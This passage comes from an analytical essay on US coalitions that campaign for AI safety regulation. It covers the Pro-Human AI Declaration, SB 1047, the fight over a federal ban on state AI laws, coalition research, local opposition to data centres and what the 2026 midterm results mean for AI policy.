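The meeting's page lists staff from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the attendees, but neither organisation is on the published list of signatories. The list doesn't show why other groups signed or why these two did not. The two may have disagreed with the text, or they may avoid joint statements.

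### Thirty-three principles for several kinds of voter

The declaration groups its principles under five themes. The table matches each theme to the closest values in Schwartz's circle. The matches are rough because the declaration doesn't use his terms.

| Theme | Principles | Examples | Closest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off switch; no superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Security, self-direction |
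| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; broadly shared benefits | Universalism |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploitation of children's emotional attachment; protection for families and faith communities | Benevolence, tradition |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; freedom of speech and religion | Self-direction |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives | Security, universalism |

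This appeal is much wider than Common Cause campaigners recommend. It draws on three of the four larger groups of values and gives little room to the fourth, self-enhancement. A conservative pastor can sign to protect the family and a civil-liberties lawyer to protect privacy, without either adopting the other's priorities.

On a generous count, 14 of the 33 principles are clearly about AI safety regulation. Seven of these concern human control, one concerns testing chatbots before release, and six concern liability, independent standards and related matters. The other 19 cover broader issues, including monopolies, bailouts, personal data, the labelling of AI content and whether machines can be legal persons.

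None of the principles is about the environment, though concern for nature is part of universalism, and none mentions discrimination, a central worry of many AI-ethics groups. An environmental charity that opposes data centres would find almost nothing in them on its own subject, but at least one environmental justice network signed.

The declaration does not mention copyright or collective bargaining, so the AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a supplemental statement alongside it. In the statement, the institute supports the declaration's "spirit" and accepts its five themes, but adds eight policies, including stronger labour rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in the development of AI. It also rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. The Project Liberty Institute signed the declaration in strong support of the general vision, but noted that the provisions on liability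 and competition would need further work. In the terms of the Advocacy Coalition Framework, these partners agreed on who should control AI and left many secondary questions open.

Demands so far beyond safety were probably not needed to win over voters. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, 83% agreed that powerful AI systems need an off switch, compared with 77% for protecting children from exploitation and 69% for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe. Polls that only measure agreement tend to produce high figures, but support for the safety demands compared well with support for the others. The wider demands may have done more to attract organisations, which answer to members with particular concerns.

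### "Protect What's Human"

In February 2026, a few weeks before it released the declaration, the institute launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release announcing the declaration, puts the campaign's budget at up to $8 million and lists five states where the ads were running: Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

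In *'Protect what's human': Activists in $8m advertising blitz against AI*, Combs describes two of the 60-second ads. One is about whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The other includes the line "our hands built America" and ends with a call to regulate AI. The first would suit parents, and the second appeals to workers' pride and to patriotism. The two ads give different reasons for supporting the same campaign demand.

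Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign and signed the declaration. The lawsuits ended in a settlement. Garcia was already campaigning on chatbots and children, and had testified to Congress, before she took a prominent part in the campaign. The institute gave her a larger platform and a broader demand.

The institute paid the $8 million for this campaign, so the figure doesn't show how much its partners were willing to spend. The money lets a coalition reach people its members couldn't reach alone, but it also associates the coalition with the institute's reputation. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

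### A ban that everyone could oppose

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. AI-safety groups opposed the clause alongside child-safety groups, unions, artists, and state attorneys general and governors, including many Republicans. No single organisation convened this alliance, and its members mostly wrote letters and campaigned separately.

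The groups opposing the ban on state AI regulation didn't have to agree on what good regulation would look like. Tennessee had a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, other states had rules on sexual deepfakes, and AI-safety groups hoped that states would regulate the most powerful models. Keeping the ban out of the bill protected the existing laws and left states free to pass new ones. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the clause could leave technology companies free to exploit children, creators and conservatives.

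On 1 July 2025, the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to one. The margin makes the alliance look stronger than it was. A compromise between Blackburn and the ban's main supporter had just collapsed, and once the clause was certain to lose, even its supporters had little reason to vote for it. Combs reports that the White House kept trying to weaken state AI laws after the vote.

Groups with different interests have the best chance of uniting around a defensive demand, such as opposing a ban on state AI laws. Ten groups that each favour a different law can all oppose the ban, but they would have to bargain for months to write one law together.

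### One sentence on superintelligence

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence also made one demand, though a far more radical one. It called for the conditional prohibition that the declaration later repeated. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement in response to companies that openly aimed to build superintelligence.

The first signatories were mostly famous individuals. Combs names Richard Branson, Susan Rice, Glenn Beck, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Prince Harry, Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon. Five of these seven also signed the declaration in March 2026. The institute had evidently built contacts it could use again, as the broker explanation predicts.

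The institute's list of demands grew much longer once it sought the support of organisations as well as individuals. This may be because a celebrity can endorse one sentence about superintelligence without consulting anyone, while a union has to explain to its members how that sentence concerns them. The prohibition has not become law.

### California's first attempt

One such alliance formed around SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, before the institute began to assemble national ones. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it with three sponsoring groups: the Center for AI Safety's action fund, Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on economic inequality, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. SAG-AFTRA, the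 actors' union, also supported it. Several large technology companies opposed it.

Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Twelve days earlier, he had signed two laws that protect performers from unauthorised digital copies of themselves, so the actors' most direct interest never depended on SB 1047. This case shows that a government can meet one partner's demand while refusing the demand that the whole alliance shares.

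The relationships survived the defeat. Staff from the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and Encode (the youth organisation's current name) were among the participants in New Orleans, and SAG-AFTRA signed the declaration. Losing together may have built some of the trust that political scientists consider important.

| Case | Main partners | Common demand | Trigger | Organisers and money | Result |
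|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | AI-safety, youth and economic groups; actors' union | Safety plans and outside audits | A state senator's bill | Three sponsoring groups | Legislature passed it; governor vetoed it |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Child-safety groups, unions, artists, state officials | Removal of the ban | A clause in a budget bill | No single organiser | Senate removed the clause, 99–1 |
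| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, celebrities, conservative commentators, faith leaders | A conditional prohibition | Companies' plans to build superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Many signatures, no prohibition |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Unions, faith and parents' groups, progressives, conservatives | 33 principles | Fear that AI will replace people; federal deregulation | Future of Life Institute, which also ran an $8 million ad campaign | 313 listed organisations |

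The two alliances that focused on a bill had a clear test of success. The other two produced texts, which can help lead to a law but don't show what any partner would do to get one passed.

### A value, an opponent or several interests?

Several partners have publicly explained why they joined, though their statements may only show how they want the decision to be seen. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, whose voter research is discussed above, said in the press release that AI must work for the good of the family, American workers and the common good. He accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant families and the human person.

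Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America told Nguyen about the psychological effects of life online, an unfair distribution of wealth, and the contempt he believes Altman and Musk have for ordinary people. He also mentioned the existential threat to humanity. Joe Allen compared AI to poison in the water supply, which people of any party would oppose. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute calls work "an essential element of human dignity".

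Toscano, Minsky and Allen all speak of people and humanity, but they seem to connect those words with different values. Toscano's emphasis on the family is close to benevolence and tradition, and Minsky's concern with wealth is close to universalism. In written comments to NBC, Allen compared the issue to free speech and argued that everyone, even one's opponents, should have some say over the technology, which is closer to self-direction. They may share a deeper value, such as respect for human dignity, but almost nobody rejects such a value, so it can't explain why some organisations signed and others didn't.

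Their opponent is easier to identify, and campaigners on the right and left describe it in similar terms. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told NBC that AI should benefit humanity and "not just Silicon Valley CEOs". Ekō, a left-wing campaigning group that says it has 23 million members, collected signatures for the declaration. Its petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), warns that billionaires are treating the whole world as a laboratory.

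Only four of the seven partners whose explanations bear on the question blamed technology companies or their leaders. The seven were Toscano, Minsky, Allen, Steinhauser, Ekō, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute wrote mainly about workers' rights, and Allen wrote mainly about the technology.

An alliance can also create hostility. The Advocacy Coalition Framework includes a "devil shift", the tendency of people in a political conflict to see their opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they probably are. This tendency strengthens ties within each coalition. Some partners may have come to New Orleans with a specific complaint about chatbots or jobs and left with a stronger dislike of Silicon Valley.

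Separate interests played a part. Weingarten said that her union's guidelines for AI in schools were on a "parallel track" with the institute's work. According to Nguyen, Weingarten thought the union could have pressed on its own for child safety, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if they faced several unions, religious organisations and some conservatives together. This argument for pooling power doesn't require the partners to like or resemble one another. Weingarten described the result as a strategic alliance of political opponents.

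On the event's page, participants describe their work with the same variety. Joann Bogard, who lost her 15-year-old son to a dangerous social-media challenge, wants companies to design safe products. A participant from the Women's Media Center came to the subject because of sexual deepfakes, and one from the American Security Foundation studies antisemitism in AI systems. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, called most directly for an alliance. It argued that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reasons, and that the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety hurts both.

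But interests don't fully explain these alliances, because some partners signed a text that left out things they wanted, including collective bargaining and copyright protection. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that protecting copyright had strong support in both parties in a March 2026 poll paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. Leaving copyright out would therefore not have spared the alliance an unpopular demand. A partner might sign anyway because it agrees with the general policy, hopes for help with its own demand later, or sees little downside.

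Few of these explanations depend on a fear of extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observes that the new allies don't necessarily share the AI-safety movement's most extreme fears. This is the main attraction of such an alliance for an AI-safety group, because the group doesn't have to persuade a teachers' union that AI could kill everyone before the union supports independent oversight. The drawback, as with campaigns on near-term harms, is that partners may not defend a limit on superintelligence.

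Most of these alliances involved brokers. After New Orleans, their work continued through Humans First, which organises both conservatives and progressives against the power of large AI companies. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that the Center for AI Safety incubated the group and gave it an initial loan, to be repaid from donations. Jeremy Ornstein, who attended the New Orleans meeting for the Center for AI Safety, became a movement strategist at Humans First, and Joe Allen became a senior fellow. The connection may have helped a political partnership last beyond one document. It also means that the alliance includes somewhat fewer independent organisations than it appears to.

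None of this shows that money bought anyone's support. Allen said that people could inspire a pro-human movement but not engineer one, and the teachers' union had its own position on AI before it signed. But the fight over state laws was the only one of the four cases without a central organiser, and it had a deadline and a clause that threatened every partner at once. In the other three cases, which had no such threat, somebody had to find the partners, pay for the meetings and draft a text.

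The cases fit shared policy beliefs and a shared opponent better than shared deep values, and the involvement of brokers explains who took part.

That conclusion is based on organisations that joined and the reasons they chose to give in public. The Future of Life Institute knows whom it invited and who declined. If it shared that list with researchers in confidence, they could ask those who joined and those who declined about their values, their view of AI companies, what they hoped to gain and how well they already knew Tegmark, and compare the answers.

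## What holds such alliances together, and what breaks them?

A union and a conservative commentator can sign the same declaration and never speak to each other again. In *Coalitions of Contention*, a study of the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization, Levi and Murphy (2006) use the term "event coalition" for organisations that come together around a single protest. Gould, Lewis and Roberts, in *Blue-Green Coalitions*, retell the best-known scene from Seattle, in which an environmentalist dressed as a sea turtle and a truck driver from the Teamsters union declared their love for each other's groups.

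Levi and Murphy compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions in Seattle. Common interests and a common way of describing the problem were necessary but not enough. Each organisation also had to expect some benefit from pooling resources, and to convince the others that it would keep its promises and help settle disputes.

The alliance against the federal ban on state AI laws resembled an event coalition. Once the Senate removed the clause, musicians and AI-safety groups had no shared task left. An alliance for AI safety regulation has to last longer, because it must get a law passed, watch regulators write the details, and defend the law when the next government wants to repeal it.

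### When the threat fades or the money runs out

Much of what researchers know about lasting alliances builds on *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg, 1986), a study of American abortion-rights groups. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of the field, reports that these groups worked together when they faced a threat, such as cuts to public funding for abortions, and when they saw an opportunity. Staggenborg attributes this partly to money. Supporters give more when a victory or a defeat seems close, so organisations compete less for donations and can spare staff for joint work. When money is short, organisations put their own needs ahead of the alliance.

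An alliance can therefore weaken in quiet periods even if nobody in it has changed their mind. It can also weaken because some partners think they have won. Van Dyke and Amos describe an American antiwar coalition that dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem.

Something similar could happen with AI. Companies will probably keep developing more powerful models whoever is president, but under a Democrat, progressives who joined partly to resist Trump's deregulation might relax, and conservatives might leave because they don't want that president's officials to supervise AI. Parents' groups might also relax after a partial success, such as a strict law on chatbots and children.

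The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, an alliance of unions and environmentalists, lasted ten years. According to Van Dyke and Amos, it relied on the unions' staff and communication channels, and it collapsed when these resources declined and the partners' differences and misunderstandings grew. The Pro-Human alliance also relies on one member, the Future of Life Institute, for staff and money. Paying for the next joint campaign's staff themselves would be better evidence of the partners' commitment than a few hundred more signatures.

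A group that depends on a richer partner can also change what it asks for. The Ogoni, an indigenous people in Nigeria, won the support of Greenpeace and Amnesty International by playing down their main goal of indigenous rights and autonomy and emphasising environmental damage and economic exploitation. AI-safety groups often worry that partners will dilute their demands, but a small parents' group allied with them has as much reason to worry that it will end up campaigning about superintelligence.

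### Partners who remain opponents

How much partners need to agree depends on how closely they work together. In the late 19th century, three American groups campaigned for purer food for different reasons. Western farmers blamed big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food gave people a taste for alcohol, and the National Consumers' League wanted women to protect their households. A historical study that Van Dyke and Amos cite found that these varied reasons broadened the coalition. But a formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands, whose members had to plan together, argued so much over strategy and framing that it struggled to mobilise people.

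So a joint statement on AI can tolerate large differences that would wreck a joint office, but it is less clear whether it can tolerate outright opposition between its signers. Whittier, in *Rethinking Coalitions*, studied feminists and conservatives who both campaigned against pornography in the United States in the 1980s. They objected to it for different reasons, wanted different laws, and opposed each other's wider movements. They cooperated little, and mostly in covert or partial ways. Whittier argues that this wasn't a coalition, and calls such groups "collaborative adversarial" movements.

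These relationships are unstable because each side risks its reputation with its own allies. They can turn into open opposition once the shared issue is settled or people lose interest in it, as essentially happened over pornography. Whittier thinks they become true coalitions only if the participants change their ideology or break with their own movements.

The teachers' union and Steve Bannon fit this description fairly well, except that their names appear on the same public list. After seven months, it is too early to tell whether working with an opponent draws less criticism when the subject is AI, or whether the criticism will come when the alliance has to choose a bill.

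An alliance can also break when an old difference becomes more important. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, once worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and domestic violence. After the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*, abortion became central to American feminism, and Feminists for Life found it harder and harder to attract partners. The left-right alliance on AI could face the same problem if a bill required companies to stop chatbots from giving racist answers, a rule some partners would see as fairness and others as censorship.

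Rules for making decisions can limit the damage. In one alliance that Van Dyke and Amos describe, community groups left it to unions to represent workers. In another, an interfaith coalition, ordinary supporters questioned those who acted for it, which helped keep the leaders in line with the members. An AI alliance would need to decide, for example, who may accept an amendment. Suppose legislators offer to keep outside audits in a bill but drop liability. Giving every partner a veto would let one small group block the deal, while giving each one vote would let a dozen small groups overrule a union with more than a million members. Partners could instead agree that each may endorse the amended bill in its own name but must consult the rest before endorsing it in the alliance's name.

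### One building, three reasons to oppose it

Opposition to data centres shows these problems most clearly. Residents near a proposed site may worry about noise and electricity bills. An environmental group cares about emissions and water use wherever the data centre is built, while an AI-safety group cares about the models its computers will train. All three can ask the same planning meeting to refuse the project, but the developer can divide them by offering a concession that satisfies only some of them.

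| Offer | Residents | Environmental group | AI-safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wind and solar power for the site | Still hear the noise, and may not want the turbines either | May drop its main objection | Gains nothing, and loses if a private power supply lets the centre open sooner |
| Yearly payments to the town and a cap on household bills | Many would accept | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |
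| Cooling that uses less water | Helps if local water is scarce | Pleased, unless the system uses more electricity | Gains nothing |
| Independent safety tests of models trained there | Gain little | Gains nothing | May drop its objection |
| Moving the project to another state | Get everything they asked for | Emissions move elsewhere | The company trains the same models elsewhere |

(These are the likely reactions of groups that want only what the last paragraph gives them. Real residents include people who worry about extinction, and people who want the construction jobs.)

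The offer to move shows how little the partners may have in common. It gives residents everything they want, but it does nothing for an AI-safety group unless so many towns refuse that companies run short of computing power. The offer of safety tests creates the opposite problem. If the AI-safety group accepts it and leaves the alliance, residents still have to listen to the fans at night and may well feel used.

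One deal can lead to another. Suppose the residents and the environmental group each value stopping the project at 100 points, and the three partners together have a 50% chance of stopping it. Staying in the alliance is then worth 50 points to each:

value of staying = chance of winning × value of winning = 0.5 × 100 = 50

The developer offers the residents payments and sound barriers worth 60 points to them, and they accept. Without the residents, the chance of stopping the project falls from 50% to 30%. The environmental group would have rejected an offer of clean power worth 40 points at the earlier odds, but it now accepts because continuing to fight has an expected value of only 30 points (0.3 × 100). The AI-safety group is left alone, though nobody has broken a promise or acted irrationally.

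The partners could promise at the start to refuse separate offers, but Levi and Murphy's point about commitment applies here. The residents would have to turn down 60 points to get 50, so they need a reason to keep the promise, such as help they will want from the others later. The partners could also make one combined demand, for a centre that is quiet, runs on clean power and trains only models that have passed independent tests. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a mixed package of guardrails persuaded many people to accept a data centre. However, a town's planning board can enforce a noise limit much more easily than it can check an AI model. A local campaign may therefore be more useful to an AI-safety group for meeting future allies for a state law than for winning safety rules.

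Partners may also disagree about facts. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, says AI-safety people and broader anti-AI groups struggle to agree on subjects such as data centres' water use. An AI-safety group that thinks a partner exaggerates the problem shouldn't repeat the claim. It can give its own reasons for opposing the data centre and leave water to others, much as the food reformers did with alcohol.

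### The dispute over breadth

Some AI-safety campaigners would rather avoid these entanglements. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay, imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit Earth. Between television appearances, she posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be right, but people will start to wonder whether the asteroid is real.

The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since it involves asking governments to regulate some of the richest companies in the world, but objects to adding politics that the cause doesn't need, such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It uses climate change as a warning. Campaigners appealed to people's concern for their children and for polar bears, but companies that stood to lose money worked for decades to make the issue look left-wing, and activists helped them by taking up other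 left-wing causes. To avoid this, the essay recommends that AI-safety organisations take no position on other subjects, that their public figures keep other opinions to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader movement ("normies" is slang for ordinary people). It describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy of Humans First, which organises both progressives and conservatives, argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. The industry has far more money. Leading the Future, a network of political funds whose backers include investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million.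 McCoy thinks the AI safety movement can match the industry's power only by allying with people who have power of their own, such as workers and voters.

A broad alliance might also be easier to trust, because a nurse or a pastor who argues for audits is harder to dismiss as part of a close-knit AI-safety community. Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that this community tends to seek money, government influence and control over information, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether its motives are good. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the funder Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and that many researchers, funders and company employees are friends, housemates or partners. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's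 main funder.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, raises the common objection that campaigns on near-term harms would push existential risk off the agenda. He also doubts that the laws a popular movement would demand, such as a halt to new data centres, are necessarily good policy. He fears that a clumsy movement would waste experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. McCoy's side can reply that extinction already ranks so low among public worries that it may need other causes to get on the agenda at all.

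Leicht's side can fairly reply that experts have won policy changes without mobilizing the public. Transformer attributes a 2023 executive order by President Biden, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act to work done mostly behind the scenes. But Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has postponed some of the act's requirements. Rules that depend on a few sympathetic officials may not last after those officials leave.

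The climate example is also weaker evidence for keeping a movement narrow than it seems. If fossil-fuel companies spent decades making climate change a partisan issue, they might have succeeded even if activists had never mentioned another cause. A reader of the essay points out that almost half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action, so the American partisan split isn't universal. Another commentator, responding to Ngo's essay, expects AI safety to become partisan in the United States simply because more people are paying attention to it. If so, staying narrow would only delay the split, though a delay could be valuable if it gave Congress time to pass a law.

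The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. An AI-safety group can join a teachers' union in signing a letter that asks for outside audits without adopting the union's views on school funding. It is harder to decide whether to campaign on AI's effects on jobs or electricity bills, since these won't determine whether humanity survives. Van Dyke and Amos find that organisations that work on several issues are more likely to join coalitions and can link single-issue groups. Humans First could provide that link while specialist groups keep to safety tests and audits. This would keep the specialists' message clear, although opponents might still blame every group for what any of them says.

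### The rift between AI ethics and AI safety

Relations between AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers are often bad. Ngo mentions that ethics researchers have strongly criticised the safety community over whose values AI would follow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, say the two fields compete for attention and funding. They distinguish four ways of dealing with this: trying to discredit the other side, ignoring it, sharing a platform while pursuing separate agendas, and "critical bridging", which means stating disagreements openly while working together on common problems.

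To find such problems, they collected 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of research groups and individual researchers. One team member read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels from a list of risks. The labels could come from the other field's list, so a safety paper could count as dealing with an ethics problem.

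Ethics papers were most often about discrimination, exclusion and toxic language, and safety papers about badly specified or badly evaluated systems. Environmental inequality, the management of workers by algorithm, and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision came up almost only in ethics papers, while self-improving AI and colluding AI agents came up almost only in safety papers. But papers in both fields raised concerns about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, secrecy about training data and weak governance.

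One audit law could address these shared problems. An auditor who can see a model's training data and repeat the developer's tests can check for both racial bias and dangerous abilities. The alliance would come under strain if legislators agreed to fund only one kind of check.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the papers' wording was, and found that the two fields have grown more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. They warn that AI writing tools may be part of the reason, since these make scientific papers sound alike. Even a real convergence would be in research topics, and people who study the same topic can still refuse to work together. Most of the organisations that lobby or protest also don't publish research papers.

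The researchers prefer critical bridging and criticise the third approach, in which each side keeps to its own agenda, because it misses problems that involve both fields. That is probably right for running a research programme, but a political alliance may not need as much, judging by the research on loose coalitions. An ethics group and a safety group could support the same audit bill for different reasons, without agreeing on which danger matters more. The data-centre campaigns are a harder case, because ethics researchers already study AI's unequal environmental effects and would be more natural partners there than AI-safety groups.

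### Support from AI companies

AI companies have mostly worked against regulation. Dickens, who reviewed AI-safety advocacy for Rethink Priorities, concludes that most of the companies' policy spending is counterproductive for this reason. But some have backed particular bills. Elon Musk supported California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and, after legislators made some of them, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks.

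An endorsement like this helps by undermining the argument that no company could operate under the rules. It can also lead the alliance to settle for less. One change Anthropic wanted in SB 1047 limited the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. SB 53 requires published plans but no outside audits, and Anthropic had been publishing a safety policy for two years, so the law required little new of it. A coalition that wants audits could find the company's approval treated as proof that the weaker law is enough.

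Any company support may be a problem for partners who joined because they distrust Silicon Valley. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which a company warns that its technology could be catastrophic and then presents itself as the responsible firm that should build it first. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, has compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. An AI-safety group that employs former company staff may welcome Anthropic's endorsement, while a union sees it as confirming its suspicions about the group.

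The alliance could still welcome any company's public endorsement of the text as written, while refusing its money and giving it no say over amendments. This policy would resemble the data-centre partners' promise to refuse separate offers, and would be just as hard to keep when a legislator says the company's version is the only one that will pass.

### Roadblocks and firebombs

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, he had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Some people outside the AI world cheered the attack on social media, though a few Instagram comments aren't enough to judge public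 opinion.

Researchers call a movement's most confrontational members its radical flank. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that these members can help moderates by drawing attention to an issue, or harm the whole movement by making it look bad, particularly if they use violence. Her example was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with drawing attention to insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

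This is suggestive at best. The protests took place in autumn 2021, when gas prices were rising steeply, and expensive heating would have made people more interested in insulation anyway. To separate the effect of the protests from that of prices, researchers would need to compare places or weeks with similar prices but different amounts of protest.

Dickens found in earlier research that peaceful protests increase public support, contrary to what many people expect, and found some evidence that violent protests backfire. Blocking a road is illegal but not violent, so it falls somewhere between the two. Most AI groups have so far avoided breaking the law.

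Disruptive protest could break an alliance even if it raised public support for the cause. Teachers' unions and churches have to explain their partners to their members, so a union might withdraw its name if protesters chained themselves to OpenAI's doors. The union also can't easily find out in advance who might do such a thing, because anyone can join a protest group's chat server.

An employer has more control over its staff than a coalition has over its partners. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. (He later said he regretted the language and had meant that people would want to shut the work down.) A coalition has no employment contract to end, so its partners need to agree beforehand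 which tactics they rule out and who will speak to the press within hours if someone uses one anyway.

Transformer suggests that a broad, organised movement gives angry people something better to do than attack someone. It notes that decades of climate activism haven't led to the violence against oil executives one might have expected. However, the man police arrested in April had apparently already found an organised group that forbids lawbreaking. If he did throw the firebomb, access to a peaceful movement wasn't enough to stop him, though it may stop others without anyone knowing.

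## Does public support turn into votes and laws?

An alliance can last for years and still achieve nothing if legislators don't vote for what it wants. The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave legislators mixed signals about AI. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, with 1%.

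### When opinion moves policy

*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed about 30 studies and found that opinion affected policy in roughly three-quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect. The effect was stronger on issues that people considered important. Politicians take a bigger risk when they ignore the public on these issues, because voters are more likely to notice and vote against them.

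Burstein later argued that estimates like his were too high. Pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent, so researchers have little data on the many obscure bills where legislators could ignore the public. A bill on AI audits may be closer to those obscure bills than the polls suggest, since people favour audits when asked but few put AI among their top issues.

A gloomier and more famous study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). It covers 1,779 policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, Gilens and Page estimated support among people on middle incomes and among the affluent, recorded which side the major interest groups took, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. With each measure scaled from 0 to 1, their main result was:

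chance of adoption = constant + 0.03 × middle-income support + 0.76 × affluent support + 0.56 × interest-group support

If you already know what affluent people and interest groups want, knowing what ordinary citizens want barely helps you predict what the government will do.

Critics doubt that the method can separate the influence of ordinary citizens from that of the affluent, because the two groups usually want the same things. Middle-income support had a coefficient of 0.64 when it was the only predictor. Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that the model can badly underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found only 185 proposals on which majorities of the middle class and the affluent disagreed. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%, a difference of about 11 proposals.

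For a campaign on AI, it probably matters more that policy changes are seldom adopted, whoever wants them. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. An audit bill with 80% support would therefore have had a less than even chance of passing in that period, even before accounting for lobbying.

Congress's rules explain part of this. A bill has to pass both houses, usually with 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and then avoid a presidential veto or win two-thirds of each house to override it. Opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. Jesse Hunt, spokesman for Leading the Future, the industry-backed network of political funds, said after the election in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

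### Data centres lose, and so do Republicans

Local ballots turned opinion into policy more directly than Congress could, though some measures were only advisory. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments. More than half of the contests were in Ohio, and trackers disagree about the total, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

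Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a Newsweek panel that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that voted for restrictions. That is good news for anyone who wants a bipartisan coalition, but it isn't clear these voters were thinking about AI safety. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults nationwide, in which 65% opposed a local data centre. When asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers.

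Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and several of the party's winning candidates had campaigned against data centres or for AI rules. Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on building data centres, beat Governor Greg Abbott in Texas. Sherrod Brown won the Senate race in Ohio after attacking tax breaks for data centres. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats in the House.

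Democrats were doing well nearly everywhere, so these victories don't show that AI was a winning issue. About two-thirds of voters said that Trump's policies had fueled inflation, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). Suppose Democrats gained an average of eight points where their candidates attacked data centres, and seven points in similar places where they didn't. The attacks would then have added about one point, however many winners credited them. To estimate the real figure, researchers would have to match candidates by district, opponent and spending.

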